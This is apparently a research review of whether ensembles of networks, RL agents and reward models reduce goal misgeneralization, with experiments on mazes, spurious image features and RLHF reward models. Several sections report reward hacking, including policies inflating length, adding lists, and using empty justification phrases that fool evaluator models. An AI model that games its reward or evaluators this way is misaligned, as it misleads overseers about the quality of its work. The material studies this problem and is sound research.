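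The steering was incomplete. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous data, and with enough further training the networks went back to relying mainly on simple features. Teney and colleagues also needed validation images that separated the two features, which designers lack in a goal misgeneralization problem. Still, the result suggests that varying the activation function could help members of an ensemble make different mistakes, since it may lead them to learn different features where varying the random seed would not.

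In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) reused the stacked digits and vehicles to train networks in successive rounds, with a method designed to make them learn additional features. Networks from later rounds carried substantially more information about the vehicles. Results like these show that the extreme bias reported in 2020 comes from standard training and network designs, and that it can be weakened.

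### Do ensembles add robustness?

Deep ensembles usually do better than their members on shifted images, but they also do better on ordinary ones. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues asked whether the gain on shifted images is larger than the gain on ordinary images would predict. For single networks, accuracy on ordinary images predicts accuracy on shifted ones fairly well. If networks with 95% accuracy on ordinary images typically get 85% on a shifted set, an ensemble with the same ordinary accuracy is "effectively robust" only if it gets more than 85% on that set.

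The trend came from 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The ensembles compared with them each combined four networks that differed only in their random seeds. The shifted images included newly collected test sets, photographs from another source and artificially corrupted images. The ensembles followed the same trend as single networks, and the coefficients of the two fitted lines differed by at most 1%. Ensembles that mixed different designs did no better by this measure.

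Abe and colleagues also examined whether disagreement between networks indicates a distribution shift. The uncertainty of a prediction can be measured by $U=1-\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. An ensemble's uncertainty then equals the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between them. If two networks each assign 50% to the same two classes, the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.5, all of it from the members' own uncertainty. If each network is certain of a different class, the ensemble's uncertainty is still 0.5, but all of it comes from their disagreement.

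The networks disagreed more on shifted images. But among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, they disagreed nearly as much on ordinary images as on shifted ones. In a case where the researchers could compute exact Bayesian inference, it did give extra variance on unfamiliar data. They conclude that the members of a deep ensemble are not true posterior samples, which counts against using them in place of the posterior when the data shift.

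Ensembles still reliably raise accuracy on both kinds of image. A larger single network can often provide the same benefit, and its gains on individual images correlated strongly with those of an ensemble. However, in tests that fitted a linear classifier to networks' internal features, Yunis found that independently trained networks together performed much better than one larger network. The two results needn't conflict, because combining internal features keeps information that averaging outputs may lose. Abe and colleagues didn't study the case closest to goal misgeneralization, in which a shift isolates a fragile feature and makes it misleading.

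### Varying the number of backgrounds

Hidayat's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2026), did isolate such a feature. Hidayat placed black silhouettes of handwritten digits on photographs and gave each digit its own set of $N$ backgrounds. A network could therefore succeed in training either by reading the digit or by memorizing which backgrounds go with which digit. There are 10 backgrounds to memorize when $N = 1$ and 640 when $N = 64$. The main test reassigned the sets of backgrounds to different digits, so a network that relied on the background would usually be wrong.

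With few backgrounds, the networks' predictions almost always matched the background, and averaging helped little. At $N=4$, eight networks averaged together scored 42.1%, compared with 37.5% for one. At $N=8$, averaging raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%, a gain of 17.1 points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8). Most of that gain came from adding the second network. From $N=32$ upwards, single networks already scored above 91%, which left few errors to correct. Accuracy with the original pairing of digits and backgrounds was high throughout, so improvement on that pairing can hardly explain the gain at $N=8$.

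The share of test images whose prediction matched the background's old digit also fell at $N=8$, from 26.9% to 16.3%. (The ensemble's accuracy and this share add up to more than 100%, so the background's old digit must still have been the correct one for some images, and even a perfect classifier's share would be above zero.) Averaging could produce this drop even if no member relied less on backgrounds, as long as the members' background-driven errors differed.

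The gain also depended on the training loss. The figures above come from networks trained with squared error. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, averaging did not help at $N=8$, where the reported differences imply about 38% for a single network and 37% for eight. The largest gain with cross-entropy was 5.3 points, at $N=16$. Larger networks kept following the backgrounds at higher $N$, presumably because they could memorize more of them. For one larger design, averaging two networks gave no clear gain at any $N$, and a single network beat the pair by 25 points at $N=16$ with about as many parameters. That comparison is rough, because Hidayat excluded runs that failed to learn the training task.

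### When averaging helped

An appendix to *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* describes a similar test, in which Izmailov and colleagues altered ten pixels in each training image to reveal the digit, then tested the networks on images without that signal. Posterior averages did better here than on corrupted images. With a convolutional network, the average scored 64.3%, compared with 48.6% for a single network and 73.0% for a deep ensemble. With a simpler, fully connected network, it scored 90.8%, and the other two each scored 88.7%. The new prior did not improve on these results. The altered pixels vary a lot in training, so a prior based on variation allows them large weights.

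The table compares single networks with deep ensembles in the two tests where the fragile feature was under the experimenters' control.

| Fragile feature | Training condition | One network | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4 per digit, squared error | 37.5% | 42.1% (8 networks) |
| Background | 8 per digit, squared error | 71.3% | 88.4% (8 networks) |
| Background | 8 per digit, cross-entropy | about 38% | about 37% (8 networks) |
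| Telltale pixels | Fully connected network | 88.7% | 88.7% (10 networks) |
| Telltale pixels | Convolutional network | 48.6% | 73.0% (10 networks) |

The large gains came when single networks often failed but could still read many of the digits. Separate runs also seem to have differed in which images they got wrong. In Hidayat's tests, the choice of networks for a small ensemble affected accuracy most at intermediate $N$, where the gains were also largest. Averaging did little or nothing when a fragile feature was so easy to learn that every run relied on it, and it added little when single networks already ignored the feature.

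## Experiments with agents trained many times on the same task

An average of agents can only reflect the goals that its members learned, so its usefulness depends on how much those goals vary between training runs. Researchers have measured this variation in small mazes, where training takes little enough compute to repeat hundreds of times.

### How goals vary between random seeds

Besides their work on CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated this experiment in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and noticed that the agents see a shrunken image of the maze, in which the line vanishes about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. To fix this flaw, they rebuilt the task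 with pure colours and a smaller maze, which also cut the training time per agent from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They then trained over 1,000 agents, usually 100 for each version of the task. Agents trained on the same version differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and training mazes.

Each agent then ran through 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and one moving at random took 96, so it was easy to tell whether an agent had kept its skill. The researchers measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. Agents stepped on the other object by accident in about 20% of mazes, judging by a test with an invisible object, so a score of 80% counted as a full preference.

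Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the gem to the red line, though several equally skilled agents had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. They probably differed because the network receives the image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow mixes red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that relies on the red channel has trouble seeing a green line and goes for the gem. One that relies on the green channel can see both objects and chooses the line, which has the shape it knows from training. Which channel an agent uses can change with the seed. The maze backgrounds contained more of some colours than others, which may be why so few agents chose the red line. On black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were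 much more alike.

The colour channel doesn't fully explain the agents' preferences. Another 100 agents trained to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible in only one channel, so the researchers expected them all to learn the same goal. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, and the researchers don't know why. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled.

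If the designers wanted the agents to seek lines, averaging would not have helped in the original test, because most agents went for the gem. If the agents were evenly split between the two goals, a small ensemble's goal would depend on which seeds it included. An average would almost completely hide a goal that only one agent in 512 learned, whether or not it was the intended goal.

### How goals vary with training history

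Brown and Young varied what the agents trained on and used one seed for each training history. The goal objects in their mazes combined three colours with four shapes. They trained 12 agents to find one object each, then trained copies of those agents to find a second object, which gave 108 agents for the main analysis. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

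Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score $s$ and modelled the probability of choosing object A over B as $\sigma(s_A-s_B)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This figure leaves out near-ties and is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had also seen a distracting object in training.

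Shape usually outweighed colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow line, so which feature an agent prefers may depend on details such as the network's design and how the objects look on screen. It also depends on the object. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Brown and Young fitted a simple model in which training on an object raises the value of its features by different amounts. If all values start at zero, the cross shape ends up with 67% of a red cross's value in the fitted model, but the diamond shape ends up with only 44% of a red diamond's.

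Goals from early training also persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two objects shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent that trained only on the red cross.

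The fitted model predicts which object an agent prefers from the agent's training history, without using its seed. It is right in 79 to 88% of clear-cut pairs, depending on how one counts episodes in which the agent reached neither object. It did almost as well on training histories left out of the fitting. Agents with the same history would therefore probably share many preferences, and an ensemble whose members had different histories should be more diverse than one whose members differ only in seed. Brown and Young's data can't confirm this, because they trained only one agent on each history.

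### Voting favours the commoner goal

Suppose each of $M$ agents learns the intended goal with probability $p$ and otherwise learns one particular proxy goal. If $M$ is odd and the two goals call for different moves, the probability that a majority votes for the intended goal is

$$P_M=\sum_{k=(M+1)/2}^{M}\binom{M}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{M-k}$$

With $p=0.3$ and five agents, the terms for three, four and five correct votes are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, which add up to about 16%. With $p=0.7$, the total is 84%.

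| Chance that one agent learns the intended goal | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 45% | 41% | 31% |
| 55% | 59% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |

Voting amplifies whichever goal is more common, and larger ensembles amplify it more. Designers therefore can't tell whether voting will help unless they know whether $p$ is above one half. The intended goal can win without a majority when there are several proxy goals that call for different moves. For example, if 40% of agents learn the intended goal and 20% learn each of three such proxy goals, the intended goal will usually win a large vote.

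The formula assumes the agents' goals are independent. Once the designers have fixed the task, the network and the training method, agents trained from different seeds are independent, but those shared choices also determine $p$. Suppose every agent learns the intended goal in 30% of tasks and no agent does in the other 70%. On a randomly chosen task, the chance that most agents have the intended goal is then 30%, whether there are one, five or five hundred of them.

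*Adapter Thickets* (2026) reports a related problem in language models, where voting means sampling many answers to a question and keeping the most common one. Reinforcement learning makes individual answers more accurate but also more alike. On a set of mathematics tests, for three of the four models, a vote among 16 answers was less accurate after full training than before it.

Designers can also choose one agent from several seeds instead of averaging them. With $p=0.3$, the chance that at least one of five agents has the intended goal is $1-0.7^5$, or 83%, compared with 16% for a majority vote. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach with robots that learn in simulation to insert a peg into a hole. With some seeds, the robot learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again, which needs precise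 timing and often fails on a real robot. The researchers added random noise to each policy's actions in simulation and kept the policy that succeeded most often. Success under noise correlated well with success on real hardware. This test works because the robot's task is clear and only its reliability is in doubt. To choose between agents with different goals, designers would need to test them in situations where those goals lead to different behavior.

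### Averaging agents to avoid lava

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to a direct test. Its first experiments used a 5-by-5 grid with one goal square, worth +1, and one lava square, worth −1. Stepping into the lava counted as a catastrophe, while running out of time was an acceptable failure. Each agent's network estimated the value of every possible move, and the agent took the move with the highest estimate. Even after training on 1,000 grids, single agents still walked into lava in new ones. Averaging the estimates of nine agents, each with its own random starting weights, significantly reduced the number of catastrophes. In one example, one of the nine agents would have stepped into the lava on its own, but the average avoided it.

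Kenton and colleagues then trained five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels of a simplified CoinRun in which lava was the only hazard. They combined the agents by majority vote on each move, and also by averaging their logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Neither method did significantly better than a single agent, apart from a slight improvement with 10 levels. The researchers suspect that the results differed from those in the grid because of timing. In the grid, the agent reaches the lava one step after the wrong choice, but in CoinRun it may jump and land in lava several steps later, when it can no longer change course. After training on few levels, disagreement among the agents did help to predict a fall one step ahead, which could be useful for agents that use ensemble agreement to decide how to act.

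However, this experiment measured whether averaging makes up for a shortage of training levels, not whether it reduces goal misgeneralization. Training punished catastrophes (falling into lava), and the test levels came from the same source as the training levels, with the coin on the right, so we can't tell from the scores which goal the agents had learned. A shortage of levels should be an easier problem than goal misgeneralization, because agents that have seen too few levels are likely to make different mistakes from one another. Averaging still didn't help much in CoinRun, which is discouraging, although an experiment with only five agents could have missed a modest benefit.

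### Several goals in one network

The voting calculation gives each agent a single goal, but one network can have several competing tendencies. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent from the work of Langosco and colleagues. During training, the cheese it had to reach was always in the top-right 5-by-5 region of the maze. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the route to it split off from the route to the top-right corner. The agent got the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes and in others went towards the corner instead.

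Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would get the cheese. The agent was more likely to get it when the cheese was close to the corner, few steps from the point where the routes split, or close to that point in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after allowing for the number of steps, although only the number of steps affects how soon the agent gets its reward.

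The agent's network also represents the cheese, unlike the CoinRun agent that showed signs of not representing the coin. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels (grids of internal values) that track where the cheese is. Changing a single value in one of these channels often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. So this agent misgeneralizes partly because of how it weighs the cheese against the corner.

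*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the same network and suggests that its parts work much like a vote. Some channels push the agent towards the cheese and others towards the corner, and the last layers add up these pushes. High values in one channel pushed the agent up. In mazes like those in training, this almost always led towards the cheese. In other mazes where the channel's values were high, the agent still went up 95% of the time but usually missed the cheese. Altering that channel raised the agent's success from 40% to 52% in mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. A channel that pushed the agent right behaved almost identically, so adding the two would not cancel their error.

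The post's author guesses that the agent first learned to go to the corner, then partly learned to go to the cheese, and that training stopped once the agent succeeded every time. This would fit Brown and Young's finding that early goals persist.

Combining several agents like this one would probably preserve the conflict. Suppose three agents go to the cheese if it is within 4, 8 and 12 squares respectively, and otherwise go to the corner. A combined agent that follows their majority vote goes to the cheese if it is within 8 squares. Voting removes the differences between the agents, but the combined agent still ignores distant cheese.

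Other agents seem to have the same conflict, though the evidence is limited. Mini and colleagues measured how the three distances related to success in 13 networks from the same project, each trained with a different size of cheese region. In all 13, the agent was less likely to get the cheese when the cheese was farther from the corner or more steps from the split. Straight-line distance from the split had a less consistent effect. It made success less likely in nine networks and more likely in one, and had no effect in three. Averaging might cancel some of the effect of straight-line distance, but the other two effects would remain.

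It may also be hard to remove an unwanted goal from each network before averaging. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent that has to collect a blue, a green and a red key before it can reach a gem. Its network uses the same channels for all the targets, at different levels of activity. The agent normally took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding one constant to every value in a layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time.

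### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have averaged separately trained agents and measured how often the average pursues the wrong goal. One could run this experiment in the grid where Elliott and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese, a simplified version of an environment from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). An experimenter can set the share of training levels in which the cheese may appear away from the corner. The most informative settings are those in which some seeds produce agents that seek the cheese and others produce agents that go to the corner, because averaging can change little when nearly all agents learn the same goal.

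The experimenter would train perhaps 100 agents at each setting and test them with the cheese away from the corner. If the agents split evenly, the standard error on $p$ would be about 5 percentage points with 100 seeds, compared with about 10 with the 25 seeds that Elliott and colleagues used. The test should record whether each agent reaches the cheese, goes to the corner or does neither, so that a loss of skill doesn't count as a wrong goal. A second test with invisible cheese would show how often agents reach it by accident.

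Researchers could then form ensembles of 5 or 25 agents from the same pool without further training. If the ensembles' success rates matched the voting formula, averaging would only be amplifying the more common goal. A higher rate would suggest that the agents had mixed goals and that their tendencies to go to the wrong places partly cancelled out.

The experiment should compare several ways of combining agents, because agents with different goals can interfere with each other over the many moves of an episode. Suppose one agent gives the moves left, right and up probabilities of 0.85, 0.01 and 0.14, and another gives them 0.01, 0.85 and 0.14. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14, so the combined agent may go back and forth. Averaging their logits, as Kenton and colleagues did, gives 0.28, 0.28 and 0.43, so the combined agent is most likely to move up, even though neither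 agent favours that move. A third option is to hold one vote on the target at the start of each episode and let an agent from the winning side make all the moves.

It would also be useful to build ensembles from agents with different training histories. If four agents each trained with the cheese in a different corner, their preferences for corners might cancel and leave their shared preference for cheese. The fair comparison is with a single agent trained on all four corners, since it would have had the same information.

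Training time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed 40 minutes per agent for their small mazes, so training 100 such agents would take about 67 hours on one graphics processor.

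## Experiments with ensembles of reward models for language models

Researchers have done something similar to this missing experiment with language models. Developers often tune a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores the first one's answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the reward model gives $y_1$ the following probability of being the better answer:

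$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

A reward model is therefore a learned proxy for the intended goal, and it can rely on fragile features. If people preferred the longer answer slightly more often in the training pairs, the reward model may learn to reward length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists length, formatting and agreement with the user as typical examples of such features, and treats reliance on them as the same phenomenon as goal misgeneralization. Optimization then puts the reward model in new situations, because as the language model learns to earn higher scores, its answers become less like the ones that people compared.

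However, the mistake here is in the reward, which was correct in CoinRun. When a language model exploits such a mistake, researchers call it reward hacking, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as decision-making under a misspecified model. Experiments with reward models can show whether averaging produces a better learned goal, but not whether a policy trained on a good reward would pursue the intended goal. They are also a harder test than moving a coin at random, because optimization favours the answers that the reward model overrates.

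### Equal test accuracy, different choices

The main study is by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?* They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in their random seed, which here also determined the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each of these networks five times per task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The tasks were to summarize Reddit posts, to act as a helpful assistant, and to write news summaries that are consistent with the article. (For the news task, the reward models learned from labels on single examples instead of pairs.)

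The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones matched the human choice 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The reward models differed much more when used to select answers. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With $n=64$, the average score that the largest reward models gave their chosen summaries rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Other reward models from the same pretraining run gave those summaries 2.63 on average, and reward models from different pretraining runs gave them 2.35. So about a quarter of the apparent gain vanished when a reward model from a different pretraining run scored the summaries, compared with about a ninth when the pretraining run was the same.

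Two of these reward models gave the highest score to the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases if they shared a pretraining run and in 26% if they did not. Reinforcement learning made the disagreements larger, particularly when the language model could move far from its starting point. This is another example of underspecification, because the preference data didn't determine how to score the answers that optimization produces.

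### What averaging gained

Training on pairs of answers constrains only the difference between their scores for the same prompt. One reward model could add 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt and fit the data equally well, so taking the lowest or median score in an ensemble would be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. They then built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in their pretraining seeds or only in their fine-tuning seeds.

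The table gives results for Reddit summaries with the largest reward models and $n=64$. A win means that a still larger T5 reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the language model without selection.

| How the five scores are combined | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
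| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Lowest score | 86.8% | 88.3% |

A single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Averaging over pretraining seeds raised this by 4.7 points, and averaging over fine-tuning seeds raised it by 2.0 points. On the assistant task, taking the mean gained 3.7 and 2.6 points, respectively.

Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the reward model than choosing among 64 answers does. It trains the policy $\pi$ to maximize its average score minus a penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)$, for moving away from the original language model $\pi_0$. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further. The next table shows the judge's average score on the assistant task after training with the smallest reward models.

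| Penalty $\beta$ | One reward model | Mean of 5, fine-tuning seeds | Mean of 5, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the three are nearly equal. As the penalty weakens, results get worse first with the single reward model and last with the pretraining ensemble. Larger reward models are more robust according to this judge, but it was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their mistakes. A second judge, the language model PaLM 2, was not trained on those data. Its judgments also favor ensembles but show more reward hacking.

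### Mistakes that every reward model shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how the outputs had changed. On the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to about 50% with the pretraining ensemble and with three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. News summaries became short and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid contradicting the article. In each case, training with the ensemble changed the outputs in much the same way as training with its members.

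The length of the Reddit summaries resembles a proxy goal, because people slightly preferred longer summaries and optimization turned this into a strong preference. The lists are harder to explain, because the data hardly favoured them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that far from the training data all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

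Using models from different developers may not solve this either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, with a reward based on the probability an evaluator model gave to the answer being correct. With one evaluator, accuracy first rose and then collapsed while the reward kept climbing. Averaging the judgments of four models from four developers made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, because the language model learned to use empty phrases of justification that most of the evaluators accepted. Showing the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

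Theory published in 2026 gives a precise account of these limits. For a reward $r$ and penalty $\beta$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) considers $n$ reward models from independent training runs. Let $\bar r$ be the average score over all the runs that could have happened. The paper proves that the true reward of a policy optimized against the mean of the $n$ scores approaches that of the policy optimized against $\bar r$, at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. If the training procedure is unbiased, $\bar r$ is the true reward and a large ensemble recovers the intended goal. But if every run tends to overrate lists, $\bar r$ overrates them too, and adding reward models only brings the policy closer to one that writes too many lists.

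Because the formula contains an exponential, errors that many reward models share can greatly increase the odds of a bad answer. If the reward overrates one answer by an amount $N$, that answer's odds against a correctly scored one rise by a factor of $e^{N/\beta}$. Take $\beta=0.1$ and ten reward models. If two of them overrate an answer by 1 point, the mean overrates it by 0.2, and its odds rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7. If all ten do, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. We can't tell from the theorem how many reward models are enough in practice, because its proof includes a constant that can be as large as $e^{2R/\beta}/\beta$, where $R$ is the largest absolute value a score can have. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is nearly 5 billion.

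Afrin and Shihab, whose split between common and independent errors came up earlier, work out what happens when a system picks the best of $K$ answers. Suppose the error of the average score has variance $v$ and is roughly Gaussian. Then, apart from any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the average score overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

in expectation. In the earlier example of ten models with a correlation of 0.8, averaging lowers $v$ by 18%, which lowers the limit by only 9%. Going from 32 candidate answers to 12,500 raises the limit by 65%. A more thorough search can therefore easily undo what a correlated ensemble gains.

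### Penalizing disagreement

Perhaps an ensemble should do more than average. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining $k$ scores:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\gamma\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(r_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

The worst-case rule prevents the policy from exploiting an answer as long as at least one member does not overrate it. The third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement among members, scaled by $\gamma$.

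Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment, so that they had a known right answer. This model labelled the pairs of responses used to train much smaller reward models, most of which had 44 million parameters. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

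In best-of-$n$ selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules gave a higher final true score than a single reward model, by up to about 30% without flipped labels and 75% with them. With flipped labels, the true score eventually started to fall under the mean rule but not under the two cautious rules. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the problem, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it. A single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance.

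The variance among the five scores helps to explain the difference. During reinforcement learning with flipped labels, this variance grew about 2.5-fold under the mean rule but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. Under the mean rule, the policy moved towards answers that some members overrated and others did not, and a penalty on disagreement discourages this.

These results are more encouraging than those of Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preferences for two of their tasks and found that the plain mean usually did about as well as any cautious rule. The artificial set-up may partly explain the difference. The large reward model is itself a language model fine-tuned on preferences, so if it and the small ones all overrate lists, lists count as good answers and the experiment can't detect the shared mistake.

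### When uncertainty raises a score

A Bayesian treatment of an uncertain reward can be the opposite of cautious. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a common way to express reward as probability. After shifting the scores so that the highest possible one is zero, they treat $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an answer is "optimal". If $r$ is uncertain, the rules of probability say to average $e^{r/\beta}$ over its possible values, a step called marginalization. The resulting policy is the same as if the answer had a known score of

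$$\tilde r=\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

This is never lower than the mean score, and it is higher whenever the score is uncertain. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu+\sigma^2/2\beta$.

For example, suppose the original language model is equally likely to give answer A or answer B, and $\beta=1$. All reward models give A a score of 1. Half of them give B a score of 3, and the other half give it −2. B's mean score is 0.5, so it looks worse than A on average. Marginalization gives it

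$$\ln\frac{e^{3}+e^{-2}}{2}=\ln\frac{20.09+0.14}{2}=2.31$$

The favourable half of the reward models contributes nearly all of the sum, so B now beats A.

Hahami and colleagues derive the cautious version by imagining an adversary who can shift probability towards low rewards but pays a KL penalty for doing so. The formula is the same apart from two signs:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

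| Rule, with $\beta=1$ | Score of A | Score of B | Chance that the policy gives B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalization | 1 | 2.31 | 79% |
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Cautious formula | 1 | −1.31 | 9% |
| Lowest score | 1 | −2 | 5% |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1 | −2.63 | 3% |

Coste and colleagues' rules are special cases or approximations of the cautious formula. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the scores are Gaussian, the formula is exactly the variance penalty with $\gamma=1/(2\beta)$. The scores for B are far from Gaussian, and the penalty pushes B below the lowest score any reward model gave it. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also unreliable. With five members, the typical error is about 71% of the variance.

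Averaging over the posterior can lead to quite different behaviour depending on what one averages. The optimistic result comes from treating $e^{r/\beta}$ as a probability and averaging that, which gives uncertain answers a bonus. A Bayesian who instead maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty would use the mean score, since the expected reward depends only on it, and so need not favour uncertain answers. A third option is to optimize one policy for each half of the reward models and average the two policies. This is closest to posterior averaging as defined at the start, and it gives B a 46% chance, still more than the mean score would.

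All five rules give the same result when the reward models agree. If every reward model gave B a score of 3 because of the same fragile feature, B would score 3 under each rule and the policy would choose it 88% of the time.

Afrin and Shihab compared such rules on mathematics problems with checkable answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and five reward models or judges scored them. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems. Using the lowest score instead of the mean, penalizing variance, or weighting judges by how their errors covary each gave 10.8%, which is not a reliable difference. Using only the judge that had done best on separate data gave 7.5%. Across all possible panels, five judges beat single judges by 2.8 points on average (95%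 interval 0.3 to 5.8). In another of their tests, panels of four carried about as much independent information as 1.5 judges.

### Do larger models leave room for different mistakes?

Since different pretraining seeds helped most, it matters whether different seeds still produce different models as models grow. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five pretraining runs at each model size, from 14 to 410 million parameters. It measured the KL divergence between the runs' predictions of the next token (a word or part of one) at many points in training.

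The models went through four phases. For about the first 16 steps, all runs gave nearly uniform predictions. By step 256 they had become very similar, because they had all learned how common each token is. They then diverged until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, each in its own way. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ones never did. Predictions of common words and function words such as "the" became most alike. For rare tokens, the runs ended up further apart than before training.

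If larger reward models follow the same pattern, their seeds may come to agree on common features of text and keep disagreeing about unusual content. This would be bad for ensembles, since lists and length are common features. This is speculation, because Fehlauer and colleagues did not study reward models, and the models they did study were very small by current standards. Those models still differed a good deal between seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which produced most of these training runs, measured how often two seeds gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions. Agreement settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

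Convergence is a problem when models converge on the same mistakes, but it isn't bad in itself, since models that predict text perfectly would all be identical. There is evidence of shared mistakes in much larger models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

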